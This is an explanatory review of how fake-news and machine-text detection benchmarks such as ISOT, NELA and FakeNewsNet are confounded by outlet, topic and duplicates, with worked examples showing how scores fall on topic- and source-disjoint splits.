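# Confounded benchmarks for detecting fake news and machine-written text

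## What makes a detection benchmark confounded?

Detectors of fake news and machine-written text are classifiers. They label a document as real or fake, or as human-written or machine-written. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of documents with known answers. Published scores are often high. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025), a review of 248 papers on misinformation detection, found that about 70% of the papers with performance figures reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task, and some reported nearly perfect accuracy. Online platforms still rely mostly on user reports and human moderators.

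A benchmark is confounded when its two classes differ in some way other than the one the detector is meant to detect. For example, if the fake articles come from one group of websites and the real ones from another, a program that recognises the websites will score well whether or not it can recognise a made-up story.

### Three tasks that share the word "fake"

Claim verification is the task of judging whether a statement is true. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes its usual form, in which a system receives a claim with some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Fabricated-news detection is judging whether somebody reported an article or made it up, and machine-text detection is judging whether a person or a language model wrote the text. These two tasks are about provenance, the way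 a document came to exist, while claim verification is about veracity, the truth of what a document asserts.

A news item can be false and machine-written without being fabricated. Suppose a mayor tells a press conference that a flood has closed four bridges, when it has closed three. A reporter writes down the figure as given, and the newspaper uses a language model to turn the notes into a short item. A fact-checker should reject the item because its central claim is false. A fabricated-news detector should let it through because it is reported news and nobody invented anything, while a machine-text detector should flag it because a model wrote it.

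False human-written text and accurate machine-written text are common enough. In *CrisisFake*, a study of social-media posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out that people post false rumours, that AI systems can restate official warnings correctly, and that a genuine victim may use a language model to fix the grammar of a call for help. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants to rate news on one scale from human to machine and on another from legitimate to fake. The participants could not reliably tell the machine-written items from the human-written ones.

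Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested the detection of machine-written text separately from the detection of false text. They had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles, then sorted its answers by hand into true and false. A detector trained on writing style could find a single machine-written sentence inside a human article with high accuracy, but accuracy was 71% when the task was to separate Grover's true answers from its false ones. The models and detectors are old now, but the design still shows why a good score on detecting machine-written text is little evidence that a detector can identify false claims.

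The tasks also differ in what information detectors use. Xiao and Mayer found that methods for single claims tried most consistently to check content against some reference. Every method they reviewed for whole articles relied on proxies such as style, sentiment or topic. These detectors never compare an article with anything outside it, so their scores depend entirely on differences in wording between the two classes.

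### How a detector gets its score

A labelled dataset is a set of documents, each marked with its correct class. Researchers usually divide it at random into a training set, from which the detector learns, and a test set, which they hold back until training is over. For each test document, the detector outputs a number, typically between 0 and 1. It classifies the document as fake if the number is above a threshold and as real if it is below.

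Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can mislead when one class is rare. Suppose a test set holds 900 real and 100 fake articles, and the detector flags 120, of which 80 are fake. It has made 940 correct decisions, an accuracy of 94%, but a program that calls everything real would get 90% and catch no fakes. F1 corrects for this by combining precision, the share of flagged articles that are fake (80 of 120, or 0.67), and recall, the share of fake articles that are flagged (80 of 100, or 0.80). It is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.73 for the detector and zero for the program that flags nothing. AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random fake document scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

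All of these describe performance on the test set, which has the same peculiarities as the training set when the split is random. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the consequence by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. A high score on a random split therefore doesn't show whether a network detects shapes, detects positions or counts pixels.

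They call this shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when conditions change. In one of their real examples, a classifier that found pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A fake-news detector can similarly learn to recognise outlets and base its predictions on how often each one's articles are labelled fake. It can do the same with topics. In Xiao and Mayer's review, 42% of the authors working on whole articles trained on one or a few stories, such as the 2016 US election, and then tested on other texts about the same stories.

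A confound is any property that supplies such a shortcut because it correlates with the label in the dataset but isn't what the detector should detect. Some confounds reflect the world, as when people who fabricate news write more about politics than about bond yields. Others are artifacts, created when the dataset was collected or processed. Qiu and colleagues give an example from claim verification. Some datasets need examples labelled "not enough information", and an easy way to make them is to put a fixed placeholder where the evidence would go. A model trained on such examples recognised them perfectly in testing (an F1 of 1 on that label). But it had learned to spot the placeholder, so its F1 was zero when the evidence was a real passage that was related to the claim but insufficient.

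### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark contains 500 real and 500 fake articles. Of the real articles, 80% are about economics and 20% are about politics, and the split is reversed for the fake ones. Each article also has one weak textual cue to whether it is fabricated, such as whether it names a witness whom a reader could trace. The cue is independent of topic and points to the correct label 60% of the time.

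| Topic | Cue points to | Real articles | Fake articles | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | real | 240 | 40 | real |
| Economics | fake | 160 | 60 | real |
| Politics | real | 60 | 160 | fake |
| Politics | fake | 40 | 240 | fake |

The best guess matches the topic in every row, even where the cue points the other way, so the best rule that uses these two properties on this benchmark ignores the cue. That rule gets 80% of the 1,000 answers right, while the cue alone would get 60%.

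On a topic-matched test set, with 250 articles for each combination of topic and label, the topic rule does no better than chance, getting half of the articles right, while the cue still gets 60%. Anyone who had chosen between the two detectors by their scores on the first set would have picked the topic rule. In a collection with the topics reversed, so that politics articles were mostly real, the topic rule would score 20%.

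The cue affects the probabilities a detector outputs, even though it doesn't change the detector's decisions. An ideal detector trained on the first set would give a political article a 0.86 probability of being fake when the cue points to fake and 0.73 when it points to real. Its AUC would be 0.83 on the first set and 0.55 on the matched set, where its accuracy is exactly 50%.

### The formal condition

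Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a popular fake-news corpus whose real articles all come from one newswire, states the problem in terms of mutual information. Write a document as a pair $(s, c)$, where $c$ is the content that bears on truth and $s$ is everything in the text that reflects the publisher's habits of style and formatting. Let $y$ be the label. The mutual information $I(s;y)$ is the amount by which knowing $s$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when $s$ completely settles a fifty-fifty label. The benchmark is confounded when

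$$I_{\text{benchmark}}(s;y) \gg I_{\text{use}}(s;y).$$

The condition also applies with topic, length or formatting in place of $s$. In the invented example, topic provides about 0.28 bits of information about the label on the first set and none on the matched set, while the cue provides about 0.03 bits on both. The first set meets the condition if topic provides little information about whether an article is fabricated among the articles the detector will eventually face.

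Verma argues that training does not fix this because a rule based on $s$ and a rule based on $c$ can have the same error on such data. No two documents in the corpus have the same publisher but different veracity, so nothing in it favours the intended rule, and the model learns whichever signal is easier to extract. A larger model does not change that, and neither do more documents of the same kind. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why more documents don't help. Suppose that a word is unrelated to the label in the language at large, but that the person collecting the data discards each document that contains the word and has label 0 with probability $r$. Among the remaining documents with that word, the share with label 1 is $1/(2-r)$, which is one half with no bias and two thirds with $r = 0.5$. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset,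 so extra documents only make the estimate of the skewed share more precise.

Gardner and colleagues hold datasets to a stricter standard than Verma does. For tasks that test language understanding, they want no single feature to carry any information about the label, even if the correlation would persist outside the dataset. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which does correlate with praise. A company that sorts reviews may as well use it, but a test of whether a machine understands how people express opinions has to control for it. The two standards disagree about topic in the same way. If the fabricated articles in circulation are mostly political, Verma's inequality may not hold for topic, and a filter can gain something from using it. I think the stricter standard is better for interpreting benchmark scores, because points earned from topic are not evidence that a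 detector recognises fabrication.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the unwanted property a nuisance, $z$, and treat the benchmark and the outside world as members of one family of distributions over labels, nuisances and texts $x$:

$$p_D(y,z,x) = p(y)\,p_D(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y).$$

Only the middle factor, the link between nuisance and label, changes from one setting $D$ to another. A model that fits one setting perfectly can therefore do worse in another than guessing without reading the text. Their remedy starts from a "nuisance-randomized" distribution, in which $z$ and $y$ are independent. The topic-matched set above is a sample from such a distribution. Reweighting the original articles also makes $z$ and $y$ independent. Each article gets the weight $p(y)/p(y\mid z)$, which is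 0.625 for a political fake and 2.5 for a political real article, so the 400 fakes and the 100 real articles both count as 250.

Balancing topics across labels prevents a model from predicting the label from topic alone. Features that depend on both topic and label are harder to deal with, such as a word that suggests fabrication in a political story but is routine in an economic one. Puli and colleagues show that a model trained on data where the label is independent of a nuisance variable, such as topic, can still rely on these features and fail when the relationship between the nuisance and the label changes.

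### Matching

Statisticians call the general method for building such sets matching. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines it as any method that aims to equate, or "balance", the distribution of covariates in two groups. Covariates are measured properties, such as age and income in a medical study or topic, length and sentiment in a collection of articles. Researchers began using matching in the 1940s to compare treated and untreated people who had not been randomly assigned. Exact matching can discard most of the data. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six traits. Stuart also warns against matching on anything that the treatment itself may have changed, so a detection benchmark should keep some differences between its classes.

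Matching human and machine-written texts controls only for the properties that researchers chose to match. Zhou and Zhan generated each machine-written disaster post from the facts of a human-written one, so the two agreed closely in event, topic and content. A classifier that used only seven surface features, including hashtags, punctuation and length, still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.784.

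### The precedent in language inference

This problem also affected benchmarks for natural language inference, another area of language processing. In this task, a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers built the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by writing one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, whereas always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

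The workers tended to write contradictions with words such as "nobody" and "no", create neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and create entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one. The instructions included examples that did some of these things. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three models that saw both premise and hypothesis scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers doubted that deleting the easy examples would fix the data. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would create a new artifact, because the word would then mark the other two labels.

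Using language models to write the examples has not solved the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of giveaway in inference data written by language models. Newer datasets often include a check for it. Two language models given only the hypotheses from *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, had F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33% that the paper treats as chance.

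A clean result of this sort depends on which model is tested. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the equivalent test on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukrainian judicial examinations, showing models the answer options without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the correct option 38% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku could answer blind, and Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of them correctly with the question hidden.

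## Why do simple classifiers score 99 percent on a popular fake-news corpus?

The corpus Verma audited is "Fake and Real News", a dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle. It is a copy of a corpus from the Information Security and Object Technology (ISOT) lab at the University of Victoria in Canada, and researchers usually call it ISOT. It holds 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles about politics and international news, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Researchers still train detectors on it, for example in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026), and get extremely high scores. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) got a perfect F1 on a sample of 20,000 ISOT articles with a neural network and with two classifiers that only count words.

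Verma trained four classifiers of the word-counting kind. They turn each article into a list of numbers, one for every word or pair of neighbouring words in a fixed vocabulary. A term's number goes up with the number of times it appears in the article and with its rarity in the training set. If $df(t)$ of the $N$ training articles contain the term $t$, the rarity factor is

$$\mathrm{idf}(t)=\ln\frac{1+N}{1+df(t)}+1.$$

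With 27,177 training articles, a word that occurs in half of them gets a factor of 1.7, and a word that occurs in five gets 9.4. The program then scales each article's list of numbers to the same overall size, so that long articles don't count for more than short ones. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four classifiers, learns one weight per term, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability that the article is fake.

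A classifier like this ignores almost all word order and has no access to outside facts. Counting the words takes about 12 seconds, and training takes less than half a second. Even so, the best of the four classified 7,698 of 7,766 test articles correctly, with an F1 of 0.9905, after Verma had removed the obvious giveaways. The weakest, naive Bayes, which treats words as independent of each other, still had an F1 of 0.956. When Verma shuffled the labels at random to check for errors in the program, AUC dropped to 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

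### Building the corpus

*Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity* (Ahmed, 2017) reports that the corpus began with real articles from Reuters.com and fake ones from an existing Kaggle dataset, whose maker had collected them from websites that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, regarded as unreliable. The ISOT research lab describes the truthful articles as coming from several legitimate news sites, but almost all of those in the copy of the corpus on Kaggle carry the Reuters name.

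Labels in ISOT record an article's outlet, so an accurate report of a Senate vote from one of the flagged websites would be labeled fake. The "real" label doesn't show that a claim was verified either. In *fake news dataset*, a Hugging Face compilation that includes ISOT, some "real" items are lists of Donald Trump's tweets with a note that Reuters has not confirmed them. Because Reuters supplied all of ISOT's real articles and none of its fake ones, any feature that identifies Reuters also identifies the label.

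Ahmed saw early on that the choice of articles affects the score. Accuracy was 98% on a first collection, which covered several years and a wide range of political topics. Ahmed then narrowed the data to 2,000 articles about the 2016 US election, half real and half fake, from the same period, and the best result was 92%. A small training set could explain most of this gap, rather than the narrower range of topics and dates. The 2,000 articles left only about 1,600 for training, and Verma's logistic regression, with no control for topic, reached an F1 of only 0.937 with 1,358 ISOT training articles and 0.958 with 2,717.

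### Three leaks

A leak is information in a dataset that gives away the label and that a detector wouldn't have, or shouldn't use, in practice. Verma measured three leaks with logistic regression.

Every ISOT article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and "News", "politics", "left-news", "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east" for fake ones. No value occurs in both classes. Verma discarded the titles and texts, trained a classifier on the subject alone, and got an F1 of 1.000 with a vocabulary of nine words. This metadata-only probe is analogous to the hypothesis-only classifier in language inference. If a study includes the subject field among its inputs, its score is not evidence that the text distinguishes real articles from fake ones.

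In ISOT, the subject field leaks the label because real and fake articles have different subject strings. The leak is easy to miss because both classes include political news. *FakeSwarm* (2023), which proposes a detector and tests it on ISOT, argues that the subjects overlap and so can't help to separate the classes. The date field also leaks the label, because 2,926 fake articles date from outside the period that the real ones cover.

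The agency's name predicts an article's label nearly as well as its subject does. A Reuters story typically opens with a city and the word "Reuters" in brackets. That tag occurs in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. By those percentages, a rule that calls articles with the tag real and all others fake would be right 99.6% of the time. *FakeSwarm* removed the tag for this reason, and Verma removed the agency's name wherever it appeared in both classes.

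Duplicates would inflate scores even if the corpus's two classes were perfectly matched. The corpus contains 6,251 repeated texts, 6,026 of them fake. A random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Without any clean-up, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) also appeared word for word in training, so a classifier could label them correctly by memorizing the training articles. Deleting the extra copies before splitting prevents this. Verma looked only for exact copies, so rewritten versions of the same story remain, and the true overlap is larger than 19.37%.

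| Input to logistic regression | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, both removed | 0.9814 |

Fixing both problems in the text lowers the classifier's score from 99.35 to 98.14 percent, which is still far higher than one would expect from counting words to detect made-up news. Removing the duplicates lowers the score by only 0.7 points, so the classifier could evidently label most of the duplicated articles without having seen them before. Verma's claim that memorised articles account for roughly a fifth of the test score before duplicates are removed is therefore too strong.

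### The signal that remains

If the remaining signal came from a few telltale words, deleting them would make the corpus usable. Verma ran several tests on the cleaned articles to check whether the signal came from so few words.

F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984 across nine versions with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, and the smallest vocabulary did best. Cutting the training set lowered F1 more, to 0.933 with 543 articles (2% of the full training set), 0.870 with 271, and 0.680 with 135.

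In the most direct test, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights in the classifier and removed the strongest from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 was 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The scores fell so little because other words carry much the same information.

These results show that the signal is easy to learn and spread over many words. They don't show whether it comes from house style, because a general difference between the way fabricators and reporters write would also be spread over many words. The evidence for house style is the list of strongest words. For real articles, it includes "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", a Reuters label for background items. For fake articles, it includes "video", "watch", "featured", "image" and "getty". The last three come from photo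 captions and credits to the picture agency Getty Images, which have nothing to do with whether a story is made up. "Said" is weaker evidence. Reuters style is to attribute statements to speakers, but an invented story may also have fewer people to quote.

Headlines also reveal the outlet. Verma's classifier reached an F1 of 0.927 from titles alone. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, also trained classifiers on ISOT headlines, and one that looked only at the word "video" was right about two thirds of the time. A filter probably couldn't remove a difference like this. Verma argues that deleting words can't produce a clean version of the corpus, and doesn't claim to have made one.

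### New topics and new dates

To test whether the detectors depended on such habits, Verma replaced the random split with one that used the subject field to put different topics in the training and test sets. Verma trained the detectors on Reuters political stories and the fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news", then tested them on Reuters world news and the fake articles from the other three subjects.

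The best word-counting classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. It still caught 95% of the fakes, but its precision dropped from 0.993 to 0.701, so about three in ten of the articles it flagged were real.

Some of that fall has to do with the make-up of the test set. Fakes made up 46.1% of the test articles in the random split and only 11.9% in the topic-disjoint one. Write $\pi$ for the share of fakes, $R$ for recall and $f$ for the share of real articles that the detector wrongly flags. Precision is then

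$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When fakes become rarer, the detector raises more false alarms for each fake it catches, even if $R$ and $f$ stay the same. This lowers precision, and therefore F1. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists F1 among the measures that change with class proportions at fixed error rates. It lists balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of fake and real articles classified correctly, among those that don't.

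To correct for the changed proportions, Verma kept all the fakes in the test set and drew random subsets of the real articles so that fakes again made up 46.1%. The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427. Verma concludes that most of the 18-point fall came from the changed proportions and a threshold that no longer suited them.

That conclusion gives the proportions too much of the blame. Verma's figures imply that on the random split the detector missed 1.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the real articles. On the new topics it missed 5.0% and wrongly flagged 5.5%. Putting both sets of error rates into the formula gives these F1 scores:

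| Error rates | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| As on the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| As on the new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Three of the four scores match those Verma measured. The fourth, 0.973, is what the detector would have scored on the new test set if its error rates had not changed. So the rarity of fakes alone would lower the score by less than two points, and the higher error rates alone would lower it by about five. Together they lower it by 18, because a nearly tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate hurts the score much more when real articles outnumber fakes by seven to one.

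The split by date supports this reading. Verma used articles from the period in which both classes appear, training on the earliest 70% and testing on the latest 20%. Only 11.3% of the test articles were fake, about the same as in the topic-disjoint split, but F1 fell only to 0.9774. With the class proportions matched, it was 0.9914, slightly higher than on the random split. Reuters and the flagged websites presumably kept the same habits from year to year. Splitting by date, which researchers often recommend as a more realistic test, doesn't expose the shortcut on this corpus.

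Verma also reports average precision, which needs no threshold. To compute it, one sorts the test articles from most to least suspicious, takes the precision at each point where a fake appears, and averages those values. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 on the new topics. Verma is mistaken to treat this fall as a loss of ability that has nothing to do with class proportions, because average precision depends on them. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), average precision is 0.918 when half the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are, while AUC is 0.934 at both proportions. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision summarises, can even rank two classifiers differently at different proportions.

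Part of the 5.2-point drop must therefore reflect the rarer fakes, but the detector did get worse. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.948 and AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, and neither measure depends on class proportions. The fall in AUC means that a random real article scored higher than a random fake about once in 80 pairs instead of once in 2,000. A paper that gave only the AUC would make this detector look excellent, even though 30% of the articles it flagged as fake at the threshold used were real.

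### Why a larger model did worse

Verma tested whether a model that can represent whole sentences finds better evidence than word counts. The model was DistilBERT, a neural language model from 2019 with about 66 million parameters, trained on the same articles with the same splits.

| Test | Measure | Word counts | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| New topics | F1 | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
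| New topics | F1, proportions matched | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| New topics | Average precision | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| New topics | AUC | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |

On the random split, DistilBERT had more information to use than the word counters. It takes each word's context into account, and Verma left in the punctuation and digits that were missing from the word counters' input. According to *Interpretable Fake News Detection with Topic and Deep Variational Models* (2022), the fake articles in ISOT still have their original punctuation and grammar mistakes, which would help a model whose input includes them.

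Verma argues that DistilBERT's performance collapsed because the model used its extra capacity to learn the outlets' habits more exactly, so it lost more when those habits stopped predicting the label.

On the new topics, DistilBERT caught 99.9% of the fakes but also labelled about 77% of the Reuters world-news articles as fake, even though the real articles in its training data came from the same newswire. If it had relied mainly on Reuters house style, it should have classified them correctly. It seems more likely that it had learned to identify Reuters political coverage and to label most other text as fake, so topic was probably a large part of its shortcut. The word-counting classifier wrongly flagged only 5.5% of the same articles and seems to have relied more on features that all Reuters stories share.

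DistilBERT still ranked the articles well, with an AUC of 0.9654, but the scores of the world-news articles rose above the threshold. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80, though finding it takes labelled articles on the new topics. The usual safeguard, a validation set held back from the training data, didn't reveal the problem. DistilBERT's F1 on that set was 0.9995, higher than it had been for the random split.

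Over five training runs with different random seeds, the model's average precision on the new topics varied a lot (mean 0.861, standard deviation 0.057), but even the best run (0.923) scored below the word counter (0.9475). Verma tested only this one small model and didn't tune its settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a current large language model would fail in the same way.

Iceland found a similar pattern with six neural models, which beat word-based classifiers on ISOT headlines but mostly did no better than guessing on headlines from other datasets. Classifiers built from small decision trees seemed to transfer better, but class proportions complicate that comparison. One scored at least 0.748 on two of the other datasets, where 75% and 66% of the headlines are real. A program that called every headline real would score 0.86 and 0.80 on those datasets.

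### What the transfer tests can't separate

In the test Verma calls decisive, detectors trained on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles classified 1,267 statements from LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact has rated for truth. Ratings of "barely true" or worse counted as fake. AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best word-counting classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. None of them matched the 56.35% accuracy of labeling every statement real.

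The drop is large, but several things changed at once. LIAR statements average about 18 words and are claims by politicians and other public figures, while ISOT articles average about 415 words and are news stories or imitations of them. Verma acknowledges the difference in format and checked that every LIAR statement contains at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary, but this check rules out little beyond empty inputs.

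LIAR also tests a different task, claim verification. Even a perfect detector of fabricated articles would not necessarily do well on it, because somebody really made each of these statements. The failure on LIAR is good evidence that a detector trained on ISOT can't judge whether political claims are true, but weak evidence about whether it could spot a fabricated article from a website it had never seen.

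The topic-disjoint split stays closer to the original task, but it doesn't isolate topic. The fake articles' subjects may well follow particular websites, and Verma notes that they may also reflect when the articles were collected. The Kaggle data doesn't name the publishers, so nobody can use it to separate these influences. All the real articles in both sets are from Reuters, so a detector that recognised only Reuters articles would still do well. This may explain the word-counting classifier's strong ranking on the new topics.

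The natural way to test whether a classifier is detecting falsehood or just recognizing the outlet would be a source-disjoint split, in which no outlet appears in both the training and test sets. ISOT can't be split this way because all its real articles come from Reuters, which would have to be entirely in one set or the other. Testing on other collections of whole articles changes the outlet, but often changes much else too. Verma suggests building corpora in which truth varies within a single publisher, for instance from articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, or from pairs matched on topic and outlet. Researchers can also create such pairs by editing Reuters articles into false versions.

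## How much accuracy is lost when outlet, topic and length stop predicting the label?

Unlike ISOT, some collections take both classes from many outlets, so researchers can keep some outlets out of training and test on those. In three studies from 2020 and 2021, detectors that scored almost perfectly on a random split lost 17 to 28 points when tested on unseen outlets. Detectors lost much less on new topics, as long as the outlets stayed the same. Fewer researchers have studied length, but in one Urdu collection it seems to have made a detector fail completely.

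### Unseen outlets

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) uses NELA, a series of collections of articles scraped directly from news sites. Each article has the label given to its outlet by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate news outlets.

Zhou and colleagues built a source-disjoint split of the 2018 collection by randomly assigning each outlet, with all its articles, to the training, validation or test set. They made five such splits, each with a different random assignment. Both classes had the same number of articles, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They tested a logistic regression on the words of the headline and RoBERTa, a neural language model from 2019, which was given either the headline alone or the headline and the article.

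| Detector | Input | Random split | Random split, labels shuffled among outlets | Source-disjoint split (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Headline | 77.45% | 66.29% | 67.18% (4.13) |
| RoBERTa | Headline | 85.22% | 74.37% | 70.40% (4.28) |
| RoBERTa | Headline and article | 96.94% | 95.04% | 80.36% (11.91) |

The shuffled-label column comes from a test of memorisation. Zhou and colleagues kept the random split but reassigned the labels among the outlets at random, so a reputable newspaper could be labelled "unreliable". Articles from the same outlet still shared a label, but the label no longer depended on reliability, so a detector could do well only by recognising the outlet and remembering its label. RoBERTa labelled 95.04% of the articles correctly, within two points of its score on the true labels.

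Memorising outlets is therefore enough to produce a score like 96.94%. The test doesn't prove that RoBERTa memorised outlets when the labels were true, but a detector that had done so would lose a lot of accuracy on unseen outlets, as RoBERTa did.

The results for headlines are a little more encouraging. Both headline detectors did about 11 points better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so the headlines of unreliable outlets must share something beyond each outlet's quirks. It could be sensational wording or a preference for certain subjects. This shared feature let the detectors reach 67% and 70% on outlets absent from their training data.

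The average of 80.36% is uncertain. Scores in the five runs ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which outlets were in the test set. With a standard deviation of 11.91, the standard error of the average is about five points. One source-disjoint split is therefore not enough to rank detectors that differ by a few points.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa did better on outlets that resembled a training outlet with the same label. The ten outlets it classified best were closer to training outlets with the same label than the ten it classified worst. This is weak evidence, because they measured closeness with RoBERTa's internal representation of the articles. RoBERTa computes the label from that same representation, so outlets it classifies correctly would look close to others with the same label almost automatically.

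Labeling each unseen outlet by a vote over the predictions for its articles raised accuracy to between 79% and 88%, though giving every outlet the more common label would have scored 69%. RoBERTa also mislabeled some outlets with more than 1,000 articles. Its errors evidently cluster by outlet, so collecting more articles from the same outlet doesn't average them out.

### Stories that fact-checkers choose

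Labelling articles individually avoids giving a whole site the same label, but it introduces a different confound. FakeNewsNet takes its labels from PolitiFact and from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity rumours. Zhou and colleagues found that a word-count model given only FakeNewsNet headlines reached about 78% accuracy, while a model based on BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, reached 81% when given both the headline and the article. The words most predictive of unreliable stories were mostly celebrity names, such as "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while those predictive of reliable stories included "season", "awards" and "the".

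Celebrity names predict the label because of how stories are collected. Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading and can be checked, and many of these turn out to be false. Suppose that 1,000 true stories and 50 false ones mention an actor, and a fact-checker examines 40 of the false stories and five of the true ones. In the resulting data, 89% of the stories about the actor are false, compared with 5% in the press as a whole. A detector trained on these data learns to treat the actor's name as a sign of fabrication. Gardner and colleagues described the same collection bias for single words.

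Dataset builders often make this worse when they try to fix the shortage of true stories. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) notes that they commonly add articles from a few mainstream publishers, and lists FakeNewsNet as an example. The two classes then differ in who published the stories as well as in how the stories were selected. In *Fake News Theories* (2026), researchers trained a tree-based classifier on GossipCop articles and included source credibility among its features. That feature accounted for 97.2% of the total feature importance. The researchers left it out of their comparison between datasets because it hid the influence of the other features.

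r/Fakeddit contains about a million Reddit posts, labelled by where they came from, as in NELA. Zhou and colleagues got 86.91% with a model based on counts of each word in the text, slightly more than the 86.44% its creators had reported for a BERT-based model. Words that strongly predicted the label included "psbattle", which refers to photo-editing contests, and "mrw", short for "my reaction when". These words reflect the habits of particular Reddit communities and have no bearing on whether a post is true.

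Similar giveaways are common in other datasets. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) tested the datasets they could with a classifier that used only each dataset's 40 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the". Guessing gives a macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of about 50%. The classifier scored far higher on six of the nine collections of longer texts, including ISOT, and on six collections of short claims. In TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labelled false, except for some about Trump. Tweets containing "vaccines" are consistently labelled false, and those containing "marijuana" are consistently labelled true. Publication dates alone also predicted the label in three of the collections of longer texts.

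### New topics and new outlets compared

Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, used the same articles to measure how much accuracy falls on new topics and on new outlets. The corpus has 103,219 documents from 223 sources: 205 websites that PolitiFact had listed as fake-news or impostor sites, and 18 outlets that Americans trusted more than they distrusted in a Pew Research Center survey. The two classes have nearly the same number of documents, but the untrustworthy sites wrote more about Trump and his rivals, immigration and nutrition, and the trusted outlets wrote more about films and sport.

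A topic model, which groups documents by the words they share, sorted the corpus into 100 topics. Przybyła then divided the documents into five parts in three ways: at random, with each topic confined to one part, and with each source confined to one part. Each detector was trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, with each part serving once as the test set.

| Detector | Random parts | Unseen topics | Unseen sources |
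|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.76% | 99.65% | 79.60% |
| Word counts | 99.13% | 98.86% | 70.78% |
| Style features | 92.74% | 91.73% | 80.97% |
| Network that averages scores over sentences | 89.94% | 89.21% | 82.50% |

The detector that scored lowest on random splits scored highest on unseen sources. Someone choosing by the usual random-split test would have picked BERT, which lost 20 points on unseen sources, or even the word-count model, which lost 28.

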